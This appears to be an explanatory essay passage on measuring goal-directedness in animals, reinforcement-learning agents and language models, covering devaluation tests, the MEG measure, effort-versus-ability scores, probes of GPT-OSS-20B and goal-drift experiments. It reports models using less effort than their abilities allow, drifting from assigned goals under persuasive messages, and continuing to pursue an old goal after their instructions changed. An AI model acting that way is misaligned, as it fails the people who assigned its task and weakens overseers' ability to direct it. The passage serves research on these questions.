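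Suppose a press brings a pellet 90% of the time, a pellet is worth 1, and grooming is worth 0.2. A model-based agent multiplies 0.9 by 1 and presses. A model-free agent has stored a value of 0.9 for pressing, so it presses too. Then the pellet's value falls to 0. The model-based agent multiplies 0.9 by 0 and starts grooming at once. The model-free agent still has 0.9 stored, so it keeps pressing. If each unrewarded press lowers the stored value by 10%, the agent presses 15 times before it switches to grooming.

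*Predictive representations* (2024) reports that rats tend to press less after moderate training or in complex tasks, but keep pressing after extensive training. The same rat could therefore pass the test early in training and fail it later, so a result applies to the particular behaviour tested rather than to the animal as a whole.

Passing these tests shows that the behaviour depends on the outcome's current value and on knowledge that the action produces it, which is good evidence that the system represents the outcome. It doesn't show who chose the goal or that the outcome is an ultimate end. A robot that delivered cups only to earn praise would also pass, because it would stop delivering them if they no longer earned any.

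An appetite alone would not be enough to pass the test. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, a meal worth 27 to a hungry animal can be worth −9 once the experimenter has fed the animal up to its set point. Whether the animal then stops pressing the lever for food depends on how it chooses its actions. If it is model-free and has pressed only when hungry, it still has a high stored value for pressing, so it would keep pressing and fail the test. The robot that kept visiting its dock after an engineer fitted a permanent power supply would fail in the same way.

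A full rat can also press less simply because it is less hungry, whether or not it knows what the lever delivers. Experimenters therefore compare rats that have eaten their fill of the food the lever delivered with rats that have eaten their fill of a different food. A general loss of appetite would reduce pressing in both groups, so a larger drop in the first group suggests that the rats know which food the lever delivers.

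The devaluation test has encouraged some people to equate goal-directed behaviour with model-based choice. A forum post, *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, discusses two players of noughts and crosses. One searches for the best move, and the other looks up each move in a table. They play identically, but only the searching player seems to be trying to win. A reply points out that strong model-free systems such as AlphaStar, which plays *StarCraft II*, also seem goal-directed. Gwern's recurrent network, which learned to switch levers, suggests why. If training often made outcomes worthless, a model-free method could produce a network that passed the test.

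*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2025) goes further and argues that an agent can have intent without planning. People do many things on purpose without deliberating, such as braking at a red light. But the philosophical account the paper relies on requires that the person consciously formed a relevant intention at some point. A model-free agent may never have done anything comparable, which weakens the analogy with people.

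Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a version of the test for AI agents. One copy of an agent briefly learns to earn rewards by responding to cues, while an identical copy trains for much longer. The experimenter then sets the reward for one outcome to zero in a separate phase, or tells the agent that it is now worthless, and tests both copies without feedback.

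A language model might pass the test because its training text describes how people behave when a reward loses its value. Simple tasks also have many possible solutions, so Schulz and Scheuber think behaviour alone would reveal little. They would also silence any pathway in the network that links a cue directly to a response, if researchers can identify one. If the agent then stops responding for the worthless outcome, a habit had been overriding its knowledge of what each response earns. If it continues, that knowledge may be weak. People can fail for this reason too. In one experiment, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for worthless outcomes more often than healthy participants, but they also knew less about which response earned which outcome.

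The study of o3 by Højmark and colleagues resembles this test, because it changed what the model could expect its actions to earn.

### How much a goal improves prediction

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's standard into a number. This number, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by assuming it acts at random.

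In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. It can tell where the cheese is. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The observer predicts each action with a probability proportional to

exp(β × expected value of the action)

where β is how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. The observer uses whichever β predicts the mouse best, and then calculates

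MEG = average of [log(predicted probability of the action taken) − log(1/n)]

where n is the number of possible actions. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best β predicts exactly that. The average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives log ½, or −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19.

| What the mouse does | MEG for the cheese |
|---|---|
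| Moves at random | 0 |
| Goes towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Always goes towards the cheese | 0.69 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0.69 |
| Always goes left | 0 |

A mouse that reliably avoids the cheese gets the maximum score because its behaviour is as unlikely to be an accident as reliably reaching the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give it a negative score instead. The mouse that always goes left scores 0 only because the cheese changes sides. If the cheese were always on the left, this mouse would score 0.69 while ignoring it. CoinRun has the same problem, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment might separate true goals from spurious ones.

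They also tested the measure on a four-by-ten grid where an agent had to reach a corner without the wind blowing it over a cliff. The more often the agent moved at random, the lower it scored. An agent following the best policy scored lower when the goal area was larger, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. When they instead used a neural network to search for the goal that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent was heading for the nearest part of the goal area, so a narrower goal than the one in its reward function predicted its moves better.

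A robot that twitches constantly would score as highly goal-directed on MEG if twitching counted as a possible goal. The observer can avoid this by considering only goals about the world, not about the system's own actions. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would reveal little. The choice of variables can also make a score too low, if it leaves out what the system is pursuing.

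Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) doesn't always distinguish a means from an end. If an agent can affect an outcome next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it scores at least as high for tomorrow's state as for next week's outcome. MEG therefore gives evidence that a system pursues a goal, but no evidence about where the goal came from or whether it is the system's final goal.

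### Whether language models use the abilities they have

A mouse with poor eyesight would score low on MEG however much it wanted the cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate effort from ability. Their measure is

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

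A score of 1 means that the model did everything it could, even if it did the task badly.

The models worked in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. To find out how accurately the model could measure, the researchers separately asked it to estimate one block's height. They then simulated an agent that made estimation errors of the same size as the model's and stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

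Suppose that a random pair from a set of four blocks has an average height of 15 cm. If a model's measuring ability would let it average 16.8 cm but it averages only 16.2 cm, its goal-directedness is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67.

In the other tasks, models had to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, build such towers despite random errors and irrelevant Wikipedia text, or do all of this while measuring the blocks. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

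Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, but it still did much worse than its abilities allowed.

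These scores may reflect a stable trait, since the models came out in much the same order on every task. The order was also similar when the researchers counted how often models rebuilt a tower that kept falling down, except for the Gemini models. But the scores could instead measure how well a model combines skills, or how strongly training has taught it to be brief. Everitt and colleagues found that longer prompts didn't explain the drop and that models nearly always understood what they had to do. They accept, though, that a model may be balancing the task against other aims from its training, as an animal balances food against effort.

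The study covers only the pursuit of assigned goals, so a program with no aims beyond carrying out instructions could score 1. The results also don't describe current systems, because the researchers couldn't systematically test reasoning models, which often made up the environment's responses.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) examined 946 plans written by newer models playing the board game *Risk*, looking for explicit mentions of the final objective. Gemini mentioned it in 58.5% of its plans, Claude in 3.1%, Kimi in 1.4% and GPT-5.1 in 0.4%. Across all the models, players gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns with such a mention and 4.1 on other turns. But a player can pursue a goal without writing it down. Gemini also mentioned the objective more often when it was already close to winning, which could partly explain the difference in territory.

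### Looking for maps and plans inside a model

Bellot and colleagues proved that there are limits to what observers can infer about a system's goals from its behaviour if its model of the world differs from the world itself. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that measures based on behaviour alone fail when goals are vague or several agents are involved. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites both criticisms as reasons to look inside the model as well.

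One study tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The model received a text map of a grid between 7 and 15 squares wide and had to reach a goal square, one move at a time. It chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which is evidence against a simple habit such as always going right.

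The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always collected the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves took it towards the key. When two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training data that keys bring progress in games. It could therefore pursue the assigned goal while something else influenced its choices.

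Researchers trained probes, small networks that predict information from a larger network's activity, on the model. One probe identified what was on each square with about 70% accuracy. Its predictions of walls were imprecise, but its estimates of the agent's and goal's locations were within two squares on average. Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves. After the model had reasoned, the probe got the next move right 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Before the model reasoned, the probe got all of the next five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance.

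The researchers also asked whether the model's mistakes made sense given its internal map. On average, 57.9% of its poor moves would have been the best moves available if the map from the probe had been correct. A defender can conclude that the model often aimed for the goal but was mistaken about where things were.

There are several reasons for caution. Some mistakes would look correct by chance even on a badly wrong map, particularly on open grids, where two of the four directions often lead closer to the goal. The share of mistakes that looked correct on the probe's map was 88.4% on fairly open grids but only 37.4% in mazes. The real grid also usually predicted the model's moves better than that map did. And a model can represent where the goal square is without having the goal of reaching it, just as it represents walls. A more informative test would compare the model's activity when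 it has to reach the square with its activity when it has to avoid it.

The internal standard also requires that a representation guide behaviour. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's activity in single layers at the positions where their probes had read the map, its moves didn't change. The moves changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once at certain other positions. The probes therefore show that the model contains information about the goal and its upcoming moves, but not that it uses this information in the form the probes extracted.

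An informal check suggests that a newer model, GPT-5.1-Thinking, still navigated poorly. When fog hid most of the grid, it backtracked needlessly and headed for known dead ends, as GPT-OSS-20B did. Arghal and colleagues think such failures reflect a lack of training on similar problems. The failures are ambiguous evidence about goals, for the reason Ngo gave.

### Keeping a goal under pressure

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale for how well a system keeps a goal. It puts systems that only react at level 0, systems that can restate a goal but are easily redirected at level 1, and systems that maintain a goal within one context at level 2.

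Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this ability in simulated stock trading. A model had to maximise profit while messages urged it to reduce emissions instead, and it could not do both. The researchers measured drift as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money serving the goal − money opposing it) / total budget

A model with 80% of its budget in profitable stocks and 20% in low-emission ones therefore has a drift of 0.2.

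Over 30 steps, GPT-4o mini drifted, but GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B hardly did. When these models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a harder test, GPT-4o mini spent 32 steps reducing emissions as a temporary goal, then kept doing so for ten more steps when it should have returned to profit. Of the models that took over at that point, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps.

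A sceptic can take this as a sign that many models continue a pattern instead of pursuing a goal, much as Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspected of the models in BioBlue. A defender can point out that most models recognised the right goal in the harder test. They put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the stocks they already held, which looks more like poor execution than a change of goal. The instructions did explicitly tell them to use the whole budget, including those existing holdings.

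The goals models state also shift. *Technical Report* (2025), the study by Arike and colleagues that introduced the trading simulation, found that the longer the temporary phase lasted, the further the goals models stated at the end moved from the assigned one. Without pressure from messages, models that misstated their goal almost always described a mixture of the two objectives.

In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in a model's instructions from profit to emissions partway through, without announcing it. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, while the version that reasoned first usually switched. Menon and colleagues treat the failure to switch as drift, because the model was no longer following its instructions, but a system with a strong goal of its own would also keep pursuing it. They couldn't tell whether the models had missed the change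 or chosen to ignore it.

### Goals that nobody assigned

Language models can choose goals when someone asks them to. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared people with five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People gradually explored and learned to reach different goals, and they differed from one another. Most models either kept using a single solution or performed surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved much alike. Because the task called for choosing goals, the study provides more evidence about how models select goals than about whether they originate them.

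Szeider's models, which had no assigned task, came closer, but they were prompted to explore. Schulz and Scheuber describe checking such results by showing the prompt to models from other developers and asking them to predict what will happen. If those models can predict from the prompt alone that a model will write about its own identity, the experiment can't distinguish a goal from a likely continuation of the text. If they can't, and the behaviour recurs across runs, researchers have something to look for inside the model.

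If being traceable to training stopped a goal from being a machine's own, people would have no goals of their own either, because theirs come from evolution, upbringing and other people. Dung's requirement, that the designer didn't intentionally supply the goal, is more reasonable. If the CoinRun agents had the goal of reaching the end of the level, that goal was their own in this sense, because nobody meant to give it to them. A system can therefore acquire a goal of its own by accident, without having thought about what to want.

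Stronger evidence would come from a goal that appears in neither the prompt nor the reward function and stays the same when researchers reword the prompt. The system should find another way to reach the outcome when they block its usual route, and stop when they make the outcome worthless. Changing how the system internally represents the outcome should also change what it does. A habit might survive the rewording, but it would probably fail the other tests.
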